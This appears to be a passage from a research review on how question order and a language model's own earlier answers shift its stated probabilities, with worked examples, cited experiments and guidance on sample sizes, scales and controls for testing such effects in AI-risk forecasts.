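Cekinmez and colleagues also found stronger biases in newer models than in older ones. So although o3 did well on the games, we have little reason to assume that order effects will disappear as models improve. A model might handle two short questions in one prompt well and still give too much weight to the earliest or latest evidence in a long series.

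### What earlier research tested

Much of the earlier work on models and survey design concerned the order of answer options. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on changes known to affect people's survey answers. For 271 questions, the researchers reversed the order of the answer options and collected 50 answers to each version. They did not reorder the questions, and they recorded choices instead of stated probabilities.

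No model followed the human pattern across all five kinds of change in the study. Every model also changed its answers significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters, which people generally ignore. Earlier research found that people who are confident of their opinions are less affected by such changes, but Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent link between confidence and sensitivity in models.

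Option order matters little in some newer models, though there are exceptions, such as gpt-5-mini. In one check in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the option listed first gained only 2.1 percentage points on average. For 83% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same, even though the researchers had reversed the options for 12 of them.

Order can matter much more when a model compares two texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the summaries changed the winner for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1, because the model picked the same position both times. A judge choosing at random would do this for half the pairs, so the figures combine a preference for one position with indecision.

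Kang audits yes/no token probabilities for order effects. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) shows that in 22 open-weight models, fixing the first yes/no answer shifts the log-odds of the next answer.

### Category-first order is still untested

No published experiment seems to have randomised whether a language model is asked about the category first and then measured the probabilities it gives. There also seem to be no published experiments that reorder questions and record the probabilities stated by models released in 2026. Small or very recent experiments of either kind could easily have been missed.

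The doctor task is the closest analogy. When Claude gave nurses a 0% chance of performing surgery, effectively ruling them out, its posterior then went to 100% every time. A model that has just named "minor" as the most likely level of harm might similarly disregard the other levels and give catastrophe too low a probability. The analogy is imperfect because naming the most likely level of harm doesn't rule out the others, as a likelihood of zero does for the nurse. GPT-4o's results weaken the analogy further, because it gave the same 0% and then stated a lower posterior than it did in the other order.

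The table compares the main experiments. Only the first two rows concern question order and stated probabilities, and the second measures them indirectly.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Outcome measured | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitali and Banaji | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Likelihood questions first or last | Stated probabilities | Median posteriors moved 4 to 5 points, and median priors up to 21 |
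| *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* | o3 | Question about a draw first or second | Payoff calculated from two stated probabilities | Little difference |
| Cai and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | Nearby or distant housing project first | Support on a four-point scale | Owner–renter difference moved 0.367 points in Qwen 2.5 14B |
| Cekinmez and colleagues | Many models, older and newer | Belief stated after each item of evidence or only at the end | Bias towards early or late evidence | Opposite to people, and stronger in newer models |
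| Tjuatja and colleagues | Nine models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 | Order of answer options, among other changes | Choices | No model matched the human pattern throughout |

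## Why does a model's own earlier answer change its next one?

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so an earlier answer becomes part of the input for a later one. One explanation for order effects is that the model treats its earlier answer as if it were evidence from a better-informed source.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake a self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance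 is still 50%.

The same mistake can be less extreme. Suppose a model treats two hypotheses as equally likely. Category A has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second, so its overall probability is 0.5. If the model writes "A" and updates on it, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8,$$

and the probability of A rises to

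$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

Writing "A" a second time would raise it to about 0.76. The model has learned nothing about the world in either step.

To avoid the mistake, a model has to distinguish observations from its own actions. The expert's choice is evidence because the expert knew something, but the model chose without that knowledge, so both hypotheses should stay at 0.5 until the model sees what is in the box. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a system this distinction. They also point out that the distinction makes no difference when the model already knows which hypothesis is true, so the mistake should matter most when a model is uncertain. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives an example closer to a questionnaire, in which a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell" and then predicts its next words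 from a text that names Maxwell as the author.

### How the mistake could lower a forecast

A model learns from text by many people, so an answer can also be evidence about what kind of person is writing. Suppose half of the forecasters in the training data are optimists, who give catastrophic harm a 4% chance and name "minor" as the most likely level 90% of the time. The other half are pessimists, who give it 20% and name "minor" 30% of the time. A model that imitates the average forecaster would say 12%. But three-quarters of the texts that name "minor" are by optimists, so after writing "minor" itself, the model would say

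$$0.75\times4\%+0.25\times20\%=8\%.$$

These invented figures reproduce the fall from 12% to 8% in the example at the start. The model has predicted the text correctly, since forecasters who write "minor" give lower probabilities on average. But it was wrong to lower its own forecast, because its choice of "minor" is not evidence about AI.

If the model named another level, the same calculation would raise its probability to 18%. "Minor" has a probability of 60% in this example, so a model that named it in 60% of sessions would still average 12%, and comparing averages would show no order effect. The average falls to 8% only if the model names "minor" every time. Models often give the same answer in nearly every session, so this mistake could produce an overall order effect as well as a conditional one.

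### Sticking with a visible answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour an answer because they can see that they gave it. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and then chose again. The researchers left its first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. This comparison would be impossible with people, because they remember what they have said.

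The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice was blanked out, leaving no new information, the model never changed a visible answer. In that test, its confidence in its first choice, measured from token probabilities, was about 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible and almost exactly right when it was hidden.

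Two further experiments make simple explanations less likely. In the first, the model did an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was still using the question and not just copying its earlier answer. In the second, the effect persisted with fictional cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt. This makes it less likely that the effect occurs because models give more weight to text in the prompt than to facts learned in training.

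The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The answering model switched from that answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference well within what chance would produce. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a related effect in six open-weight models, which gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced its overconfidence.

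This result counts against the idea that models treat any answer in the prompt as evidence about the world. If they did, another model's answer should count for at least as much as the model's own, since it might reflect different knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, like the one that Luu and Stocker proposed for people judging tilted lines. But the result also fits the example of optimists and pessimists, because a writer's earlier statements predict what that writer will say next better than somebody else's statements do. A model that imitates consistent writers would behave much like one that tries to be consistent, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

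Kumaran and colleagues found the bias in GPT-4o as well, and more recent models also stick to their answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* tested this with short moral stories on which a model's verdict varied. The researchers inserted the verdict the model gave less often, then asked again without any pushback. A model that normally gives a verdict 20% of the time would switch away from it 80% of the time if it ignored the insertion. Across nine models, inserting a bare verdict cut switching to 53% of the expected rate, or about 42% of cases in this example. Inserting a verdict with a written rationale cut it to between 37% and 40% of the expected rate, or about 30% of cases. If a questionnaire asks for a reason after the category, the reason could make the category harder to abandon.

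All of these experiments asked the same question twice. The evidence is less consistent when the two questions differ, as when one asks for a severity category and the other for a probability of catastrophe.

### When a yes makes the next answer a no

Armstrong asked models two questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. The experiment covered 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six questions about each. Asking every pair in both orders gave 30 ordered pairs per subject, or 3,600 in total. The 22 open-weight models had between 0.5 billion and about 73 billion parameters.

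The instructions told each model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Instead of letting the model answer the first question, Armstrong inserted Yes in one version of the conversation and No in the other. The two versions differed by exactly one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer. Armstrong measured the difference as

$$\text{log-odds of Yes after Yes}-\text{log-odds of Yes after No}.$$

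If the second answer has a 73% chance of being Yes after a Yes and a 50% chance after a No, the shift in log-odds is about 1. Log-odds also pick up changes that are barely visible in percentages. A rise from 98.2% to 99.75%, for example, is a shift of 2. This makes log-odds useful here because the models were often almost certain of their second answer when asked that question alone. The inserted answer changed the chance of a Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest.

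The second answer often moved away from the first. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, an inserted Yes made the next Yes more likely in fewer than half of the pairs. In the other three models, which were base models trained only to predict text, it did so in more than half.

A model that becomes less likely to say Yes after an earlier Yes may be answering consistently rather than showing contrast, in the sense of exaggerating a difference. Someone who says that a tomato is a fruit, for example, has a reason to deny that it is a vegetable. But all the models got the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain why the models differed. The share of question pairs in which a Yes made another Yes more likely was 93% in the base version of Mistral 7B and 48% in the instruction-tuned version. The share also fell in the other two matched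 pairs of models, from 63% to 44% and from 74% to 52%.

In one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the direction of the effect depended on the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation. When the model answered as a survey respondent, a Yes to the first question made a Yes to the second more likely in 12% of pairs, compared with 81% when it answered the same questions as a helpful assistant. In the five other models that Armstrong compared this way, the share changed by at most about 17 percentage points.

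Logic doesn't seem to explain the 12% either. About a sixth of all the question pairs were about two good qualities of a social group, such as whether most politicians are honest and whether they are trustworthy. A Yes to one should make a Yes to the other more likely, so the answers to at least some of these pairs probably moved the wrong way.

### One direction inside the models

Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. At each token, a model holds a long list of numbers that its layers read and add to in turn. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the list just after an inserted No from the list just after an inserted Yes, which gave a direction in the model's internal space specific to that question.

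The more similar the directions for two questions were, the more strongly a Yes to the first tended to encourage a Yes to the second. On subjects that Armstrong had held back for testing, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model. Similar wording could not fully explain this.

The directions also had a large part in common. Armstrong averaged them into one shared direction for each model, then removed it by setting the model's position along it to a constant value in a range of layers, so that this position was the same after a Yes as after a No. In every model, at most 17% of the original shift in log-odds remained. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left most or all of the shift. This is good evidence that the first answer affects the second through the shared direction.

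Removing the direction also changed how some models answered a single question with nothing before it. Even with a gentler removal that skipped the first token of the text, Qwen3-4B switched between Yes and No on 34% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B on 40%. Besides recording the earlier answer, the direction apparently carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, so removing it isn't a safe way to correct order effects.

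Whether a Yes makes the next Yes more or less likely depends mainly on how the answer to the second question responds to movement along this direction. Armstrong pushed the models' internal state a fixed distance along it and recorded how each second answer moved. The answer moved in the opposite direction to the push for 0% to 21% of questions in the three base models, 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions, and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. All the models represent an earlier Yes in a similar way, but training changes how that representation affects the next answer.

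The experiment has important limits as evidence about forecasting. Armstrong inserted the first answers, and many of them must have been ones the model would never have given. A model might react differently to an answer it worked out itself. All the questions were also yes/no, so the experiment did not test whether a severity level or a written percentage has the same effect.

The measured shift also differs from a question order effect, which is the change in the second answer caused by asking the first question beforehand. Suppose a model says Yes to the second question 60% of the time after answering Yes to the first, 40% after answering No, and 60% when asked the second question alone. If it always answers Yes to the first question, asking that question first changes nothing, despite the 20-point shift. If the figure for the second question alone were instead 75%, asking the first question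 would lower it by at least 15 points whichever answer the model gave. Comparing the Yes and No cases would miss this drop because it occurs in both.

### Earlier numbers as anchors

When a questionnaire asks for several probabilities, the earlier answers also leave numbers in the text, and models can anchor on numbers as people do. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four Qwen and Llama models 100 estimation questions with nine numerical options each. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that had landed on a low or high number. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number.

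The researchers averaged the options, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a low number reduced this average by 14% of the range between the lowest and highest options, and a high number raised it by 20%. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the shifts were only 6% and 2%. Low and high numbers affected the models through much the same internal pathways, but instruction tuning changed which pathways mattered most. This resembles Armstrong's finding that training alters how a model uses earlier text.

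Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested six small, mostly older models with versions of the wheel-of-fortune question about the United Nations. He calculated the probability that each model gave to every whole percentage from 0% to 100% as its answer. The anchor usually shifted the whole distribution towards itself, by amounts that varied greatly between models. A researcher who recorded only the most likely answer could miss this shift.

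In both experiments, the number came from the prompt, not the model. Valencia-Clavijo cites other work in which a model's earlier ratings influenced its later ones, which is closer to what happens in a questionnaire. If anchoring works the same way with a model's own probabilities, a model that has just given a major AI accident a 40% probability might raise its probability of catastrophic harm above 12%. Anchoring is a weaker explanation for category-first effects, because choosing a category such as "minor" supplies no number. It becomes more plausible if the severity scale defines its levels by numbers of deaths or dollars.

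### Confidence that tracks commitment

An earlier answer could also affect a later probability by changing what that probability expresses. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model was shown its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they stated their confidence.

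Kumaran scored the stated confidence in two ways. The first score was the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model stood by had higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withdrew. The second compared correct and incorrect answers in the same way. For both, 50% is no better than chance. Across eight models and several sets of questions, the first score was on average 16 points higher than the second. Scores based on token probabilities showed no clear gap.

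Such a gap can arise even if a model's confidence is only an estimate of whether its answer is correct. If the model stands by every answer above some level of confidence, its confidence will predict that choice better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore took four models that don't reason before replying and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (a typical score of 64%) but no longer predicted whether the answer was correct (49%). This suggests that stated confidence contains something besides an estimate of correctness.

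When Gemma 4 31B finished an answer, its internal state already contained information about whether it would later stand by that answer. A simple statistical test on that state could predict this choice with a score of 94%, but could predict whether the answer was correct with a score of only 66%. Pushing the internal state along a direction related to stated confidence also changed how often the model stood by its answers.

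After a model has answered "minor", the probability it gives for catastrophic harm might similarly reflect how committed it is to that answer. This is speculative, because the models in the experiment rated their confidence in an answer they had already given, not the probability of an event. Kumaran also always asked for the answer first, so the experiment can't show what the models would have said in the other order.

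### What later text cannot change

Most current language models use causal attention, where each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the order of a prompt can affect the answer. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, barely better than with no passage.

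When the passage comes last, the model processes the options before it has seen the passage and can't revise that processing afterward. Ok and Lee tested this explanation by blocking the options from drawing on the passage when the passage came first, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. When the options came first, repeating them after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Models without causal attention, which can read in both directions, did about equally well in both orders.

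This experiment reordered the prompt, not the model's own answers, but causal attention restricts both in the same way. If a model writes a category and then a probability, the probability can depend on the category but not the reverse. This helps explain why order can matter to a model, but we can't predict from it whether the later answer will move towards the earlier one or away from it.

### Does reasoning first help?

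Reasoning before replying plausibly makes a model less sensitive to question order, but there seem to be no published experiments that switch a model's reasoning on and off while reordering the questions.

The stability of o3 in the games study fits the hypothesis, though nobody compared o3 with a version that didn't reason. Ok and Lee's results also fit. When they asked models to think step by step, the effect of moving the passage fell from 14.7 points to 7.5, and in a larger Gemini model it fell by 83%. While it reasons, a model can write about the options again with the passage already in its context.

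Other results suggest that reasoning doesn't completely remove the effect. Kumaran and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to its answers more when it could see them, although they tested it on only 150 questions per condition. The gap between sticking to an answer and being correct was no smaller in their four reasoning models than in the four others. Armstrong's experiment doesn't settle the question because it switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models that offered it.

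A model may also reason through the questions in a different order from its printed answers. If its reasoning first concludes that minor harm is most likely and then considers how likely catastrophe is, the model has written a category before the probability, whatever the order of the printed answers. A model that moves back and forth between the questions, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the games study, has more chance to revise its first conclusion.

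When the questions come in successive turns, it matters whether the model can still see its earlier reasoning. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the researchers could attach gpt-6-astra's earlier reasoning to the next request, but gemini-3.1-pro's hidden reasoning was lost. If a model sees only its earlier answer, "minor", it has some reason to rely on it, because that answer may sum up a long analysis that the model would otherwise have to repeat. Kumaran and colleagues similarly suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence behind it. A model that analyzes the question again would be mistaken to count its earlier answer as additional evidence.

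### Which explanations fit the data?

| Explanation | Which way the later answer should move | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes its answer as evidence about the world | Towards whatever the first answer supports | The effect vanished when the answer came from another model |
| The model tries to be consistent, or imitates a consistent writer | Towards whatever agrees with the first answer | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reversed direction with the system prompt |
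| The model anchors on an earlier number | Towards that number | The main tests used numbers from the prompt |
| Stated confidence expresses commitment | Towards the answer already given | Kumaran never varied the order |
| Each question uses the record of a Yes or No differently | Either way | Armstrong tested only inserted yes/no answers |

When a model is asked the same question again, its new answer tends to move toward its earlier one (assimilation). Several experiments support this, including one with recent models, and the effect depends largely on the model treating the earlier answer as its own. This suggests that the model is trying to be consistent, or imitating a consistent writer, rather than simply believing whatever it reads.

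For two different questions, only the last explanation in the table readily allows for real contrast. The others can make a Yes lead to a No only when the two answers conflict, as with fruit and vegetable. They don't explain why answers to the same questions moved closer together under one system prompt and further apart under another. Armstrong's results suggest that the direction follows no general rule, at least for yes/no questions in open-weight models.

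Category-first order falls between these cases. "Minor" and a low probability of catastrophe go together naturally, so under most of the explanations, naming "minor" first should lower the probability. That direction is more likely, but the prediction is weak. In the doctor task, GPT-4o's probability moved in the opposite direction from what its earlier answer implied. A different model, or the same model with different instructions, could also raise its probability of catastrophe after naming "minor".

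## How can an order effect be told apart from noise and faulty measurement?

A language model can give two different probabilities when asked exactly the same question twice. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had models estimate how likely statements about everyday scenes were to be true, and repeated some of the prompts in separate calls. The two answers differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. If a research team asked Qwen3-8B for the probability of catastrophic harm once in each question order and got 12% and 8%, the 4-point gap would be smaller than the model's average gap between identical calls in Jhang's study.

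### A test of category-first order

A team could test whether naming a severity level changes a model's probability of catastrophe as follows:

1. Fix the wording of both questions, the answer options and the instructions.
2. In one set of conversations, ask for the probability first. In another, ask for the severity level first and the probability in the next turn.
3. In a third set, start with an unrelated question in the same format, such as how severe next winter's storms in Norway will be.
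4. Repeat each version in many new conversations, running the three versions in random sequence.
5. Compare the answers to the probability question across the three sets.

Suppose the mean probability is 12% when the probability question comes first and 8% when it follows the question about the severity of AI harm. If it is also 8% after the question about storms, the shift isn't specific to AI harm, and any earlier question, or any earlier choice from a severity scale, might produce it. If it is 12% after the storm question, the content of the AI harm question probably caused the shift.

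The random sequence in step 4 protects against changes in the model. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that companies update models without announcing it, and cites large changes in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. A team that ran one order before such an update and the other order after it would mistake the update for an order effect.

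Further controls can separate the effect of the earlier question from the effect of the model's answer to it. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested whether models could still answer a question correctly after being pressured into a false answer. One small model was right in 41 of 46 cases in a fresh conversation, and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and the reply "I have noted the question." It was right in only 32 when its own original, correct answer replaced that reply. In a severity experiment, the same neutral reply would show whether reading the question is enough to move the probability. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also repeated its neutral text to match the length of the reply it replaced, so that a difference in length couldn't explain the result.

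Using the same wording throughout makes the comparison fair, but the result might hold only for that wording. To check, the team can repeat the comparison with a second wording, as *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did when it compared conversations with and without the model's earlier replies.

### How many calls are enough?

The number of calls depends on how much answers vary between identical calls and how small a shift the team wants to detect. If σ is the standard deviation between calls and δ is the shift, a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of calls needed in each order for a single question:

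$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a shift of 3 points, the formula gives 43.6, so the team needs about 44 calls per order. Detecting a shift of 1 point would take nine times as many.

The standard deviation of answers varies greatly between models. If answers are roughly normally distributed, Jhang's figures imply a standard deviation of about 8.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 2 for gpt-6.1-sol. Detecting a 3-point shift would then take about 126 calls per order with Qwen3-8B and fewer than 10 with gpt-6.1-sol. A small pilot on the team's own questions would therefore help the team choose how many calls to make.

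Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the noise, because that changes what the experiment measures. Suppose a model says 10% in 60% of calls and 5% in the rest, for an average of 8%. If the other question order reduces the share of 10% answers to 45%, the average falls to 7.25%. At temperature zero, the model might give only its most common answer, and the same small change would look like a drop from 10% to 5%. Lin adds that answers can vary between calls even at temperature zero.

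With enough calls, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant, so the team should decide in advance what size would matter. Jhang set this threshold at 5 points when testing whether models respond less to evidence introduced with "Someone said that". For Qwen3-8B, the difference was 2.0 points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.6, so the effect was probably real but too small to matter by Jhang's standard. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that order is harmless, either. An interval from −6 to 4 points includes zero, but it also includes shifts larger than 5 points.

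### Why more calls can't replace more questions

A thousand calls about one question can measure the order effect on that question very precisely, but they say almost nothing about the next question. Suppose order effects have a standard deviation of ω across questions. If a team asks *n* questions, with *K* calls per order for each, Miller's approach gives the standard error of the average order effect (roughly, how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth) as

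$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+2\sigma^2/K}{n}}.$$

Increasing *K* shrinks only the second part of the numerator. If ω and σ are both 5 points, a team with 1,000 calls could divide them in these ways:

| Questions | Calls per order for each question | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 10 | 0.8 points |
| 500 | 1 | 0.4 points |

Real questions can differ even more than this. In Jhang's experiment, the shift a piece of evidence caused in a model's answer had a standard deviation of 15 to 24 points across questions. Repeating the calls changed that shift by only 2 to 7 points on average. These figures are for evidence, and nobody seems to have measured how much question order effects vary across forecasting questions.

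The questions also have to be reasonably independent. Ten versions of a question about AI-assisted cyberattacks provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than ten. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

The same reasoning applies to models. Forty-four calls to one model are repeated draws from a single system, unlike forecasts from 44 people with different knowledge and habits. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that treating calls as participants makes the sample look larger than it is and the confidence intervals too narrow. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only.

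Even models from the same family can disagree widely. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked models to spread probabilities over 300 airports that a traveller might fly to. The two largest Llama models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the traveller profiles. Armstrong concludes that researchers should test for order effects explicitly because these effects differ across models, releases and system prompts.

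### Kang's audit

More calls reduce noise, but they can't fix a measure that doesn't capture what the researcher wants to measure. Kang found this when testing the QQ equality on the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The equality holds when the share of mixed yes/no answers is the same in both question orders.

Kang used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from classic surveys, three were copies with different names, and five were new. The copies, which used names such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of Clinton and Gore, checked whether the model had memorised the published results. In one framing, the model judged all 18 pairs directly. In the other, it answered eight of the survey-based pairs as an average American adult would have in a given year.

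To find the share of mixed answers, Kang asked the first question and read the token probabilities of its two possible answers. Kang then wrote one of those answers into the conversation as the model's reply, asked the second question and read the probabilities again. The same steps followed with the other answer. For example, if the model says Yes to the first question with a probability of 70%, then No to the second 20% of the time after a Yes, and Yes to the second 50% of the time after a No, the share of mixed answers is

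$$0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.29.$$

For the 13 survey-based pairs, the model answered with the letter A or B, and a key explained what each letter meant. Kang ran every pair twice, swapping the letters the second time. A model that responds only to the meaning of the options should give the same result both times.

The technical checks went well. The model gave almost no probability to anything except the two permitted answers, and in spot checks its generated answers matched the token probabilities. The problem was that most pairs were saturated, which Kang defined as one answer having a probability above 99% in more than half of the readings. This was true of 17 of the 18 pairs in the direct framing and 7 of 8 in the survey framing.

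In the direct framing, 13 pairs violated the QQ equality by more than the 2 points Kang allowed, and 5 satisfied it. Saturation makes both results hard to interpret. If a model is certain of every answer, the share of mixed answers in each order is either 0% or 100%, so the equality holds perfectly or fails completely depending on whether one answer flips. In one pair, switching from the direct to the survey framing moved the difference between the orders from about 1 point to 100.

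Satisfying the equality was not very informative either. In another pair, the model said Yes to both questions 39% of the time in one order and No to both every time in the other. Order changed the share of Yes answers to each question by 39 percentage points, but the pair still satisfied the equality because the model never answered Yes to one question and No to the other.

Swapping the letters caused a bigger problem. With the first set of letters, the share of mixed answers to the Clinton and Gore questions was 56 percentage points lower in one order than in the other. With the letters swapped, it was 92 points higher in that order. The average, 18 points higher, is far from both results. Because the result depends on whether A or B means Yes, it is weak evidence of how the model judges Clinton. Four of the 13 question pairs satisfied the equality with one set of letters and violated it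 with the other.

Before interpreting an order effect in token probabilities, a researcher should check whether the answers show enough uncertainty, whether swapping the labels changes the result, and how much probability falls outside the permitted answers. Kang recommends deciding on the first check, for saturation, in advance. The audit covered a single small model with reasoning switched off, so other models may be less saturated.

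### Which measure of probability should the test use?

When a model answers with a single token, the probability it assigns to that token is the frequency that repeated sampling would approach. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) therefore reads the choice probability for each presentation order from one token's probability. This removes the noise between calls, but it isn't possible when the model reasons before answering or its provider hides the probabilities.

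Both measures show how often a model would give an answer, which can differ greatly from its estimate of how likely an event is. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4.1 always answered "heads" when simulating a coin flip and "4" when simulating a die roll. Huang and colleagues asked a Llama model 300 times to name one destination for a traveller from Indianapolis, and it named the same Chicago airport every time. Even at a high temperature, it named only two airports. When they asked for a probability for each destination instead, the model gave some probability to about 35 airports in a single call.

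Stated distributions also tend to be closer to real human answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models described a population's responses more accurately than they reproduced them through repeated sampling, although models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do the opposite. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated distributions because earlier research had found them better than token probabilities, which put too much weight on a few answers. These comparisons concern what people choose or believe, so they are only indirect evidence for using verbalised probabilities in forecasting.

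Verbalised probabilities can be saturated too. In Jhang's first three models, between 25% and 42% of answers were 5% or lower, or 95% or higher. An answer of 100% can't rise, however strong the effect of an earlier question. A forecast of 2% may be good for a rare catastrophe, but a model that answers in whole percentages can lower it only to 1% or 0%.

Jhang tried to give answers more room to move by asking for five estimates with weights and averaging them. In Qwen3-8B, the share of extreme answers fell from about 30% to 4%, but the average response to new evidence also fell, from 18.6 points to 10.7. In gpt-6.1-sol, the average response fell only from 25.3 points to 22.8. A format that spreads out answers can therefore hide part of the effect a team is looking for.

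The verbalised probability is the natural main measure for a test of forecasts because it is the number people will use. Token probabilities can help explain a shift, but a change in them alone is weak evidence that the forecast changed.

### Points or log-odds?

The choice of scale can change which of two order effects looks larger. Armstrong used log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, because models were often almost certain of their answers.

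| Change in probability | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | +1 | +0.70 |
| 50% to 51% | +1 | +0.04 |
| 12% to 8% | −4 | −0.45 |
| 50% to 40% | −10 | −0.41 |

Going from 1% to 2% and going from 50% to 51% are both changes of 1 percentage point, but the first is about 18 times as large in log-odds. The first change requires evidence that roughly doubles the odds, while very weak evidence is enough for the second. The fall from 12% to 8% is smaller in percentage points than the fall from 50% to 40%, but slightly larger in log-odds.

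Percentage points are the better scale for calculating expected losses. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, an extra percentage point adds $1 billion to the expected cost, whether the probability started at 1% or 50%. Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence would produce the same shift. A study of rare risks should probably report both, and choose the main one before seeing the results.

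Log-odds are infinite for answers of exactly 0% or 100%, so a researcher might replace 0% with 0.5%. A fall from 5% to 0% is then a shift of 2.3 in log-odds. Replacing 0% with 0.1% instead makes the same fall a shift of 4.0. If a model often answers 0%, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did for the nurse in the doctor task, this arbitrary choice could determine the result.

### Shifts in the mean, the spread and coherence

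The direction of the effect can even depend on the scale. Suppose a model always gives 10% in one order, and in the other gives 2% half of the time and 20% the other half. Switching to the second order mainly widens the spread of the answers, but it also raises the mean probability from 10% to 11% and lowers the mean log-odds.

A change in spread can be the only sign of an order effect. In the earlier example of optimists and pessimists, the mean stayed at 12% while the answers split between 8% and 18%. If ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the split would raise the standard deviation of the answers to about 7 points.

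The team can use the same test for the mean and the spread. It calculates the difference between the two orders, then shuffles the order labels among the answers thousands of times, recalculating the difference each time. If the shuffled labels rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Spread is harder to estimate than the mean, so a test with 44 calls per order would often miss an increase in spread from 5 points to 7.

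The team should check coherence within each conversation and count how many conversations break a rule of probability in each order. Averages can hide these errors. If a model's probabilities for the four severity levels add up to 90% in one conversation and 110% in another, the averages add up to 100%. A mean can also shift between orders without the answers becoming less coherent.

### Finding out which order is more accurate

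Once a team has established that order changes the forecasts, it can score the forecasts from both orders on questions with known outcomes. For each question, it subtracts the Brier score in one order from the score in the other, then averages these differences. Miller recommends paired comparisons because they remove much of the variation between easy and hard questions. The events should have happened after the model's training data ends, or the model may reproduce outcomes from that data instead of forecasting them.

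Finding out which order is more accurate takes far more data than detecting the shift. Suppose a model gives 12% to every question in one order and 8% in the other, and 12% of the events really happen. The first order's average Brier score is better by only 0.0016. But on any single question the gap is at least five times as large, and which order scores better depends on whether the event happens. By Miller's formula, an 80% chance of detecting the average difference would require about 2,070 independent questions. If the second order gave 32% instead of 8%, about 83 questions would be enough.

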